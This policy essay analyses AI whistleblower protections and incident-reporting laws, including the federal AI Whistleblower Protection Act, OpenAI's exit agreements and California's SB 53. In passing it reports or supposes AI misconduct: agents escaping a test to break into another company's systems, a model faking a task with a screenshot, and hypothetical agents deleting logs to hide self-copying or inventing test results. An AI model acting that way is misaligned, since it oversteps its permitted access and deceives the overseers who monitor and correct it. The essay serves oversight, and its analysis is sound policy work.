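# Whistleblower Protection and Incident Reporting as Sources of Information for AI Lawmakers

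## What lawmakers can and cannot see inside AI companies

Whistleblower protection and incident reporting are two legal tools for getting safety information out of the organizations that hold it. A whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing workers who reveal wrongdoing or danger. An incident reporting rule requires or encourages organizations to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have had reporting rules for decades. Legislators are now trying to apply both tools to artificial intelligence, where a few companies know much more about the technology than any legislature does.

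Much of what lawmakers would want to know about an advanced AI model stays inside the company that trained it, including safety test results, failures during training, and which newer, unreleased models its staff already use. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most computationally demanding models) publish some information on these subjects in the technical reports that accompany a release, but they largely decide what those reports include.

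*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the gap is widest for models the public cannot use. A developer is usually the first user of its own model, and its internal version tends to be more capable than the one it sells. Staff may also run the model with fewer safeguards, especially when measuring its maximum capabilities. If developers then use these models to speed up their own research, outsiders will fall further behind. This last point is a forecast, and the paper does not quantify it. But the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into another company's systems, did involve a model that OpenAI had not released.

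Lawmakers have also missed public developments. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act contained nothing on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. If lawmakers can overlook models that were publicly known at the time, they have little chance of noticing what companies keep private.

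Arnold and Llerena recount a small case in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported that a model assigned to update a web app instead made a screenshot of a fake version of the app. If a developer's own testers caught an unreleased model faking a safety check in the same way, would the company have to tell anyone?

As of September 2026, US law did not generally require AI companies to disclose alarming behavior they found in testing. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA that month listed the rules that might apply. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident that is material to investors, every state requires notice when certain personal data leak, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. Without a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or an industry-specific trigger, a company may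 have no clear duty to disclose what it found. None of these is present when a company merely catches a model deceiving its testers, though California's SB 53 does cover some cases of a model deceiving its own developer, under narrow conditions. *United States*, Tam's overview of frontier AI rules from late November 2026, still counted the federal proposals for mandatory incident reporting among bills that had not become law.

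A member of Congress who wants to know about unreleased models has to ask. In an August 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked what information about such models matters most to national security and public safety, how hard it would be for China to steal them, and when companies expect AI to speed up AI research substantially (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He requested a staff briefing within 60 days. Lawmakers would ask such questions before drafting a bill, but the executive branch has few rights to the answers. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly withholds authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according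 to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

In November 2026 a cross-party group of House members founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to work out the causes of AI malfunctions as they happen and inform Congress's response. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community. Personal contacts are an unreliable way to learn about a failed safety test. Committees can also issue subpoenas, and Democrats, who won both chambers that month, have signaled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. But a committee has to know, or at least suspect, that a document exists before it can demand it.

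Congress lacks what Kolt and colleagues call regulatory visibility into AI companies, which means information good enough and recent enough for policymakers to choose what to regulate and how. Providing it is one of three goals they give to reporting, along with making people in industry and government aware of new risks and pushing developers toward safer practice because others will see their results. Aviation regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Similarly, a report of a new biological capability in an AI model could prompt government experts to propose further tests. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the case for telling governments more comes partly from inside the industry.

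Kolt and colleagues want the recipients of reports to be able to protect sensitive information, understand it, act on it and stay independent. Legislatures seldom have the technical staff or secure systems for this, which is a good reason to send reports to an agency first. But it is then unclear how much of the information will reach legislators.

### Two tools, and how each checks the other

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a voluntary national reporting hub, asks whether an AI company that found a dangerous new capability in its model would tell the public, notify the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. It also asks where a whistleblower would go, a question that needs a separate answer.

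Organizations file incident reports about specific events, whereas an individual whistleblower can disclose a problem even if no incident has occurred, often against the organization's wishes. For example, an engineer may warn that the company skipped a test or is about to release a model with a known danger. The engineer can also reveal an incident that the company was required to report but didn't.

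A reporting duty makes it safer for employees to disclose incidents that their company has failed to report. Ordinary US whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that these laws were little help to AI employees because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Once a statute requires a company to report certain events, failing to report one is itself a violation, and an employee who discloses that failure has a more familiar legal claim to protection. A manager who wants to hide an incident then has to consider how many colleagues know about it and could disclose it.

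Incident reports also help investigators check employees' accounts. An employee sees only one part of a company, may have misunderstood it, and may hold a grudge. Investigators can compare the employee's account with the dates and cause given in a filed report. Reports from other developers help them judge whether the problem is isolated or part of a pattern.

Neither whistleblower protection nor incident reporting can reveal what nobody inside the company has noticed. Banks wrote in his letter that OpenAI did not realize its agent was behind the Hugging Face intrusion until several days after the victim had detected it.

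### The terms that decide what gets reported

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI *incident* in the research literature as of July 2025. Their working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and *near misses*, which could have caused harm but did not, such as when an AI system makes a political deepfake for a user and social media platforms remove it before it spreads. A *hazard* precedes both and is a condition in the system that enables it to cause harm, such as a dangerous capability. Whistleblowers often want to talk about hazards, but a law that requires reports only after an event will not collect this information.

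Three US agencies defined incidents differently in voluntary guidance of October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives their definition of a "super intelligence control incident": an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The choice of definition changes how many incidents are counted. If an agent gets out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and staff stop it before it touches anyone else's systems, the event is at most a near miss under a definition based on harm, but it can be a full incident under the federal one.

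Near misses matter because they are far more common than serious harms, so a reporting system that covers only the worst events provides very little to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

The *trigger* is the legal condition that makes an event reportable, and companies read it closely. Some US states required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies then kept quiet about breaches in which thieves took the encryption key along with the data, according to research by Kesari (2023) that Wei and Heim describe; states that closed this loophole saw consumer complaints about data breaches fall by 13.1%. A trigger can even miss the event that prompted it. Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face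 breach, which began inside a test. Their bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.)

The starting point of a reporting deadline often matters more than its length. Under Securities and Exchange Commission rules, a public company has four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after determining that it is material. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would give AI companies seven days from discovery, according to PYMNTS. Suppose an AI agent crosses a boundary on July 1, the developer notices on September 20, and its lawyers conclude on October 10 that the event was serious. A seven-day deadline that ran from the date of the event would expire on July 8, before anyone knew about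 the event. If it ran from discovery, it would expire on September 27, and the developer would face no penalty for the poor monitoring that left the event unnoticed for more than eleven weeks. If it ran from the lawyers' conclusion, it would expire on October 17, and the company would have chosen when the count began.

A *safe harbor* shields whoever files a report from some or all of the penalties or liability for what the report reveals. A candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which Hoefer notes could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law protected their reports from discovery in court. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose test results may lead some developers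 to test less rigorously. However, a broad safe harbor reduces accountability because it lets a company avoid deserved consequences by reporting.

A *protected disclosure* is one that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Protection usually depends on who makes the disclosure, what it reveals and which channel they use. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still pending in Congress, would cover current and former employees and contractors who reveal security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). It would protect disclosures made through internal and external channels. AIWI, a group that advocates for AI whistleblowers, would also protect disclosure to the public when those channels have failed or the danger is imminent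 and serious.

Reporting is *mandatory* if failure to report can bring civil or criminal penalties, and *voluntary* otherwise. Mandates can generate many reports. By one estimate in Wei and Heim, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database come from device manufacturers that are legally required to report. Mandates mostly cover severe harm, so voluntary channels have to capture near misses and whatever users or outside researchers know. AI companies have reason to be wary of volunteering information because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, a company that does so draws more scrutiny than a less cooperative rival.

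Reports to an agency may be kept confidential rather than published, both to protect trade secrets and because a detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker. Kolt and colleagues would therefore share details of how developers build their models only with government, but share information about risks and safeguards with other participating developers and independent experts too. A report that reaches only a state agency with limited authority takes almost as much work to produce as one shared more widely and does much less good, so Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with governors and legislatures. Some members of Congress prefer publication. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require the largest developers to publish certain information about how they train their models,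 whether or not an incident has occurred.

### Six questions and seven dimensions

Readers can compare these laws by asking who reports, what triggers a report, how soon it is due, who receives it, which parts of it reach legislators and the public, and what sanction follows if nobody reports. These questions need small changes for whistleblower laws, because employees usually have no deadline for raising a concern and the sanction falls on employers who retaliate.

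The scholarly basis for such a comparison is Wei and Heim's seven-dimension framework, which they developed from the research literature and applied to reporting systems in safety-critical industries.

| Dimension in Wei and Heim | Options | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | All of them, indirectly |
| Actors | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Who reports, and to whom |
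| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | What triggers a report |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss, harm event | What triggers a report |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | What sanction follows |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Who reports, and at what personal risk |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | What reaches legislators and the public |

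An incident reporting system's policy goal does the most to shape the rest of its design. Wei and Heim found that few systems in practice serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs. Few companies will disclose much if reporting is voluntary and the recipient can fine them for what they disclose. Wei and Heim suggest building a separate system for each goal.

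Wei and Heim discuss reporting speed under enforcement rather than giving it its own row. They suggest that developers could send a short notice soon after discovering a severe incident and fill in the details later. They exclude whistleblowing but include systems in which an industry's employees report to a government agency. Such a system is set up to invite reports routinely, while a whistleblower law is written on the assumption that the employer may want to punish the person who speaks.

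Proposals for AI incident reporting often leave most design questions open. Wei and Heim compared 30 academic and policy articles on the subject with their seven-dimension framework and found that only three addressed every dimension. Eighteen did not address whether reporting would be mandatory, and fourteen left out what recipients would do with the reports.

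## OpenAI's exit agreements and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity. Kelsey Piper of Vox, who first reported the story, found that the agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed. OpenAI's equity did not trade on a public market, so former employees also depended on the company for chances to sell.

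Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After the press coverage, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Within days, the company released most former employees from the promise and told them they would keep their equity. But the clause could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never enforced it, because few employees would risk losing that much money.

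In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to hinder a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The rule applies to private companies, and in 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards.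 However, the rule protects only communication about securities violations, so it does little for an engineer worried about a dangerous model.

A month before the complaint became public, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, had published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

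1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and would not retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
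4. They would not retaliate against employees who shared confidential information about risks with the public after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, because it would let employees decide when the other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should use it first. All four principles were requests for voluntary promises, which a company could later withdraw.

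### Dangers that break no law

Congress has passed separate whistleblower laws for separate industries, usually after a scandal, rather than a single federal law. Sayidali and colleagues point to finance, where the collapse of Enron led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act. Both protect workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, mainly fraud on investors. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 also protects people who reveal a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but it covers only government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception.

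An AI engineer in the private sector therefore has to tie a warning to a violation of existing law. If the company has told investors that its models are safe, for example, the engineer might report the statement to the SEC as misleading. The inquiry would then concern what investors knew, even though the engineer was worried about what the model could do to the public. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face breach as an example. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model might break out of its test environment and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee.

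### What the federal bill would protect

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to private AI work. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill-tracking site LegiPlex lists H.R. 3460 as its House companion.

The original text of the proposal covers contractors as well as current and former employees, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding contractors. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a covered individual for work. The definition sets no minimum size, so the bill would apply to a small company that deploys AI as well as to a frontier developer. It also includes individual officers, which suggests that a manager could be personally liable. The bill does not cover outside researchers whom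 the company does not pay.

The bill protects two kinds of information. One is information about an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire, by theft or other means, AI technology comparable to the state of the art at the time. This covers an engineer who reports that a foreign government could steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but probably not one who reports that an agent could escape its sandbox, because no person would acquire the technology.

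An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second part is the most important in the bill because it requires no breach of any law. But it covers only the company's failure to respond to a danger. This is narrower than Sayidali and colleagues suggest when they write that the bill protects employees who disclose such a danger. An engineer who discovers a danger and reports it to an agency the same day may have no failure to report yet. The same problem arises with a first warning to a manager, since the bill uses the same definition for internal reports. A court might read the clause generously and treat the release of an untested model as a failure in itself. Congress could protect early warnings more safely by naming the danger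 itself in the definition.

Whistleblowers need only reasonably believe that what they report fits one of these definitions. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe for a danger to count as substantial and specific. California's SB 53, by contrast, generally protects safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risk.

Employees may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, they may tell a supervisor or anyone else they reasonably believe has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The list does not include journalists, the public or state legislators. Federal lawmakers have an unusually direct channel, because an employee with a protected right to speak to Congress can go straight to a senator without relying on an agency to pass the information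 on.

The bill bars employers from firing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing people for such disclosures, or otherwise discriminating against them in their terms of work, including after they leave. Someone who suffers retaliation first complains to the Secretary of Labor. They can sue in federal court and have a jury trial if the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, unless they caused the delay in bad faith.

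Complaints to the Labor Department would follow the procedures of the whistleblower law for airline workers, including its burden of proof. Under that law, an employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. This is a large advantage for the employee, because the employer controls most of the evidence about its own motives.

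The airline law also gives employees only 90 days to complain. The AI bill sets much longer limits for court cases, generally six years from the retaliation or three years from when the employee learned the relevant facts. But employees must complain to the Labor Department before they can go to court, so a person who misses the 90-day deadline may never get to use the longer limits.

If the whistleblower wins, the employer must reinstate them with the same seniority, pay double their lost wages with interest, and compensate them for other losses, including legal fees. No contract can waive these rights, and employers can't require arbitration before a whistleblower seeks relief under the Act.

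### A contractor goes to the Senate

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer pays a contractor $15,000 a month to test whether its models help with biological weapons. She finds that an unreleased model gives detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, and she tells her manager. The company schedules the release without adding a safeguard, which we assume breaks no federal law. She tells a Senate committee, and the company ends her contract.

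She would be a covered individual under the bill because she is an independent contractor paid by the developer. The danger is specific, and her warning to the manager helps her show that the company failed to respond to the danger. She does not have to be right about the model as long as her belief was reasonable. The bill would allow her to report to a Senate committee and forbid ending her contract in retaliation.

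She files a complaint with the Labor Department and hears nothing for 180 days, so she goes to court. If she wins ten months after losing the work and has earned nothing since, the company owes her double her $150,000 in lost pay, or $300,000, plus interest and legal costs. It would also have to take her back. The payment is small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the bill adds no fine. A jury trial over an ignored safety warning might worry the company more.

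Her position would be weaker if a staffing agency paid her, because the developer might not count as her employer. The bill would not protect her if she gave the same information to a reporter. Congress has not passed the bill, so today she would have to look to state law. SB 53 would probably not help her, because it protects only certain employees who give safety warnings.

The bill would also have solved only part of Kokotajlo's problem. OpenAI could not have used his equity to keep him from going to Congress. But he wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill's ban on waivers protects only the rights the bill creates. A company could still pay departing employees to promise not to criticize it publicly. The bill therefore only partly meets the first principle of the Right to Warn letter. It doesn't create the anonymous process in the second principle or protect the public warnings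 in the third and fourth.

### Speaking out without protection

Some insiders went public in 2026 anyway. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his resignation letter online, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay that criticized the company's move into advertising. The federal bill would not protect either disclosure, because both were addressed to the public.

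A public resignation attracts attention quickly, without any agency having to act, but it often gives legislators less useful information than a protected disclosure to a committee. Sharma wrote of a world in peril but did not describe a specific incident at Anthropic that a committee could investigate. People who expect a legal fight have good reason to stay vague, and once they leave they can no longer see what the company does. A protected disclosure can include test results and the names of potential witnesses, and the employee may be able to keep the job. However, the public may never hear about the disclosure, and the bill does not require the committee to act.

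Employees who object internally and stay also take a risk. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. An outsider can't tell which account is true. Under the federal bill, she would first have to show that she reasonably believed the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and that her objections contributed to the firing. If she did, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

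Grassley's case for the bill rests partly on AI whistleblowers the public has not heard from. Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill “Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector”* quotes him in June 2025 as saying that they had already come to him with concerns. So some information reaches Congress without a new law. But he is a well-known advocate for whistleblowers, so an employee's willingness to approach him is weak evidence that most employees feel free to approach Congress.

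### Do protection and rewards produce useful disclosures?

The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the SEC or the auditors. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that they had lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities changed significantly as a result.

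In the same study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues over fraud against the government can keep up to 30% of what the government recovers. Such suits are common in healthcare because the government pays for so much of it. The difference is consistent with rewards having a large effect, though healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, and the study could count only frauds that somebody eventually discovered.

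In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money by using appeals court rulings that changed whistleblowers' financial incentives under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more suits, and the government joined a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if money had mainly attracted worthless claims.

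Employee disclosures are also associated with stronger enforcement. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched employees' allegations with US enforcement cases. Cases that involved whistleblowers had higher penalties and longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. However, employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would draw heavier penalties anyway.

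The SEC's award program shows that a reward system can be productive but creates a lot of work. Since Dodd-Frank, the SEC has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, it awarded $255 million to 47 people. It received almost 25,000 tips that year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An agency that invites tips on AI would need staff to sort them, including people who understand AI well enough to recognize the good ones.

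Senator Chuck Grassley makes a similar case for the False Claims Act, which he helped strengthen in 1986. His office's *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026) credits the law with recovering about $85 billion since then. That total does not show how much the government would have recovered without rewards for whistleblowers.

Rewards can also discourage reporting. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) presented more than 2,000 employees with hypothetical misconduct and varied the legal incentives to report it. When participants found the misconduct morally offensive, a small reward could make them less willing to report than no reward. Many AI employees who worry about catastrophe probably see their concerns as moral, so offering them a token payment might deter them more than offering nothing.

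The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards. A company that retaliates would owe the whistleblower lost wages plus a penalty, but a successful whistleblower who suffered no retaliation would get nothing. The SEC's model, which gives whistleblowers a share of fines, would be hard to copy because companies aren't fined for failing to respond to a danger that breaks no law. Congress would have to pay rewards from public funds or first create penalties for the conduct itself. The bill also doesn't set up a channel for reports, whereas the New York Attorney General has a tip portal and the European Union has a whistleblower channel.

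None of this research concerns AI companies, and fraud is easier to verify than most AI dangers. Investigators can check an invoice against a payment, but experts may disagree for months about whether a model makes a biological attack more likely. The evidence on fraud is a reason to expect more disclosures from AI employees if the law protects them, but it is weaker evidence about how many of those disclosures would be correct.

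### Trade secrets and false alarms

A developer could object that the bill would expose its trade secrets. An employee who explains a danger may have to reveal how the company trained the model, which foreign intelligence services would also like to know. The bill limits this risk by protecting only disclosures inside the company and to government. But it permits disclosure to any of the 535 members of Congress, and the Constitution shields members from liability for what they reveal in official debate. Congress could reduce this risk by setting up a secure channel staffed by a few people with technical training.

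Whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets also face legal uncertainty. The bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information, so it would not cover a person who hacks into a colleague's files. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 grants immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The contractor in the example above reported a danger that broke no law, so she might fall outside that immunity. Her employer could then argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that the AI bill did not protect her. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that extends the 2016 immunity to every disclosure the AI bill covers.

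Employees can also be wrong, or can complain to protect themselves from a dismissal they see coming. The bill requires a reasonable belief, which excludes people who invent a danger but still protects those who make an honest mistake. This is sensible, because an engineer who had to be certain would often have to wait until the harm occurred. A company can still dismiss an employee who has complained but performs poorly, if it proves it would have done so anyway. The airline procedures that the bill borrows also let the Labor Department order a person who files a frivolous or bad-faith complaint to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which is unlikely to deter a highly paid researcher.

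The word "appropriately" is a harder problem because the bill gives courts no standard for judging a company's response, and safety staff at the same company can disagree in good faith about whether a model needs another month of testing. Employers would probably settle some weak cases to avoid a trial. I think that is tolerable because the bill penalizes only retaliation, so a company that ignored a warning but left the employee alone would not be liable under it.

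### Stalled in the Senate

Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter in which 22 groups urged the HELP Committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill.

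In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500 reported on November 5 that the bill was still pending, but did not name anyone who objected. Earlier in September, a single objection stopped a similar attempt on another AI bill. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for unanimous consent to advance a bill requiring emergency shutdown controls. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, and Kennedy refused his proposal for a bipartisan committee to study it.

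In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware tried a second route for the whistleblower bill, proposing nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. But by early November the Senate had not begun debating its version of the defense bill. A motion to start debate had failed in July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Democrats had blocked it over military action involving Iran and the size of the budget. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that in mid-November Senator Tim Kaine still expected the defense bill to be settled together with defense spending.

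Broader AI legislation was no further along. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had not agreed on a safety bill and that their committee would not act before the election. Klobuchar is also an original sponsor of the whistleblower bill.

Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count, and Grassley will lose his chairmanship. Half of the bill's original Senate sponsors were Democrats, so the proposal may still have support after the change of control, but someone will have to reintroduce it.

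## California's SB 53: incident reports and employee protection

While the federal whistleblower bill sat in committee, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state and forbids them from punishing certain employees who warn of danger. It also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

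Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier and asked a group of researchers for advice. In its draft, the group recommended whistleblower protection (Ramirez, *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation*, 2025) and asked lawmakers to consider whether the state needed a system for reporting harmful models to the government. The final version was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025). According to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), it advocated a "trust but verify" approach that included adverse event reporting, which means collecting reports of harm once a product is in use.

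### Which companies SB 53 covers

A company is a *frontier developer* if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later rounds of training. If the original training run took 9 × 10^25 operations and the developer then used 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would bring the model under the law. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

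Every frontier developer must report incidents and must not retaliate against employees who make protected disclosures. Only large ones have to publish a framework, send summaries of risk from internal use to the state, and run an anonymous reporting channel for staff. The fines also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but face no civil penalty under it.

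Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies meet these thresholds because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count could easily be too low. It leaves out Google and Anthropic, whose models the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), had used as everyday examples of frontier AI.

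It is probably further off now, because training runs have kept growing. The committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much computing power as those of 2023. But SB 53 doesn't make companies register. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with a new model, which has to list the model's languages and intended uses but not the computing power used to train it. By January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on whether to change the definitions of who is covered, and must consider whether outsiders can check which companies meet them.

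### What a developer has to report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

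The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

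Every category of reportable incident except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of a developer's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to tell California unless somebody was hurt. The developer also would not have to report losing control of an agent if staff caught it before it did harm. Earlier versions of the bill covered more incidents, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the requirement of actual harm among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the result as a high bar, which advocates of regulation want to lower so that the law covers more incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

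The deception category is the only one that can include near misses, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether it applies. Suppose a coding agent used inside the company deletes logs showing that it copied itself to an outside server. This is deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, and evading control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, so the developer should probably report it. If the agent instead invents a test result to finish its task sooner, the developer can reasonably conclude that the risk of a catastrophe has not changed. Many cases will fall between these two, and an engineer who wants to avoid a report will usually be able to find an argument for not filing one.

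### Deadlines and contents

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be the police, so Cal OES may not be the first to learn of the most urgent incidents.

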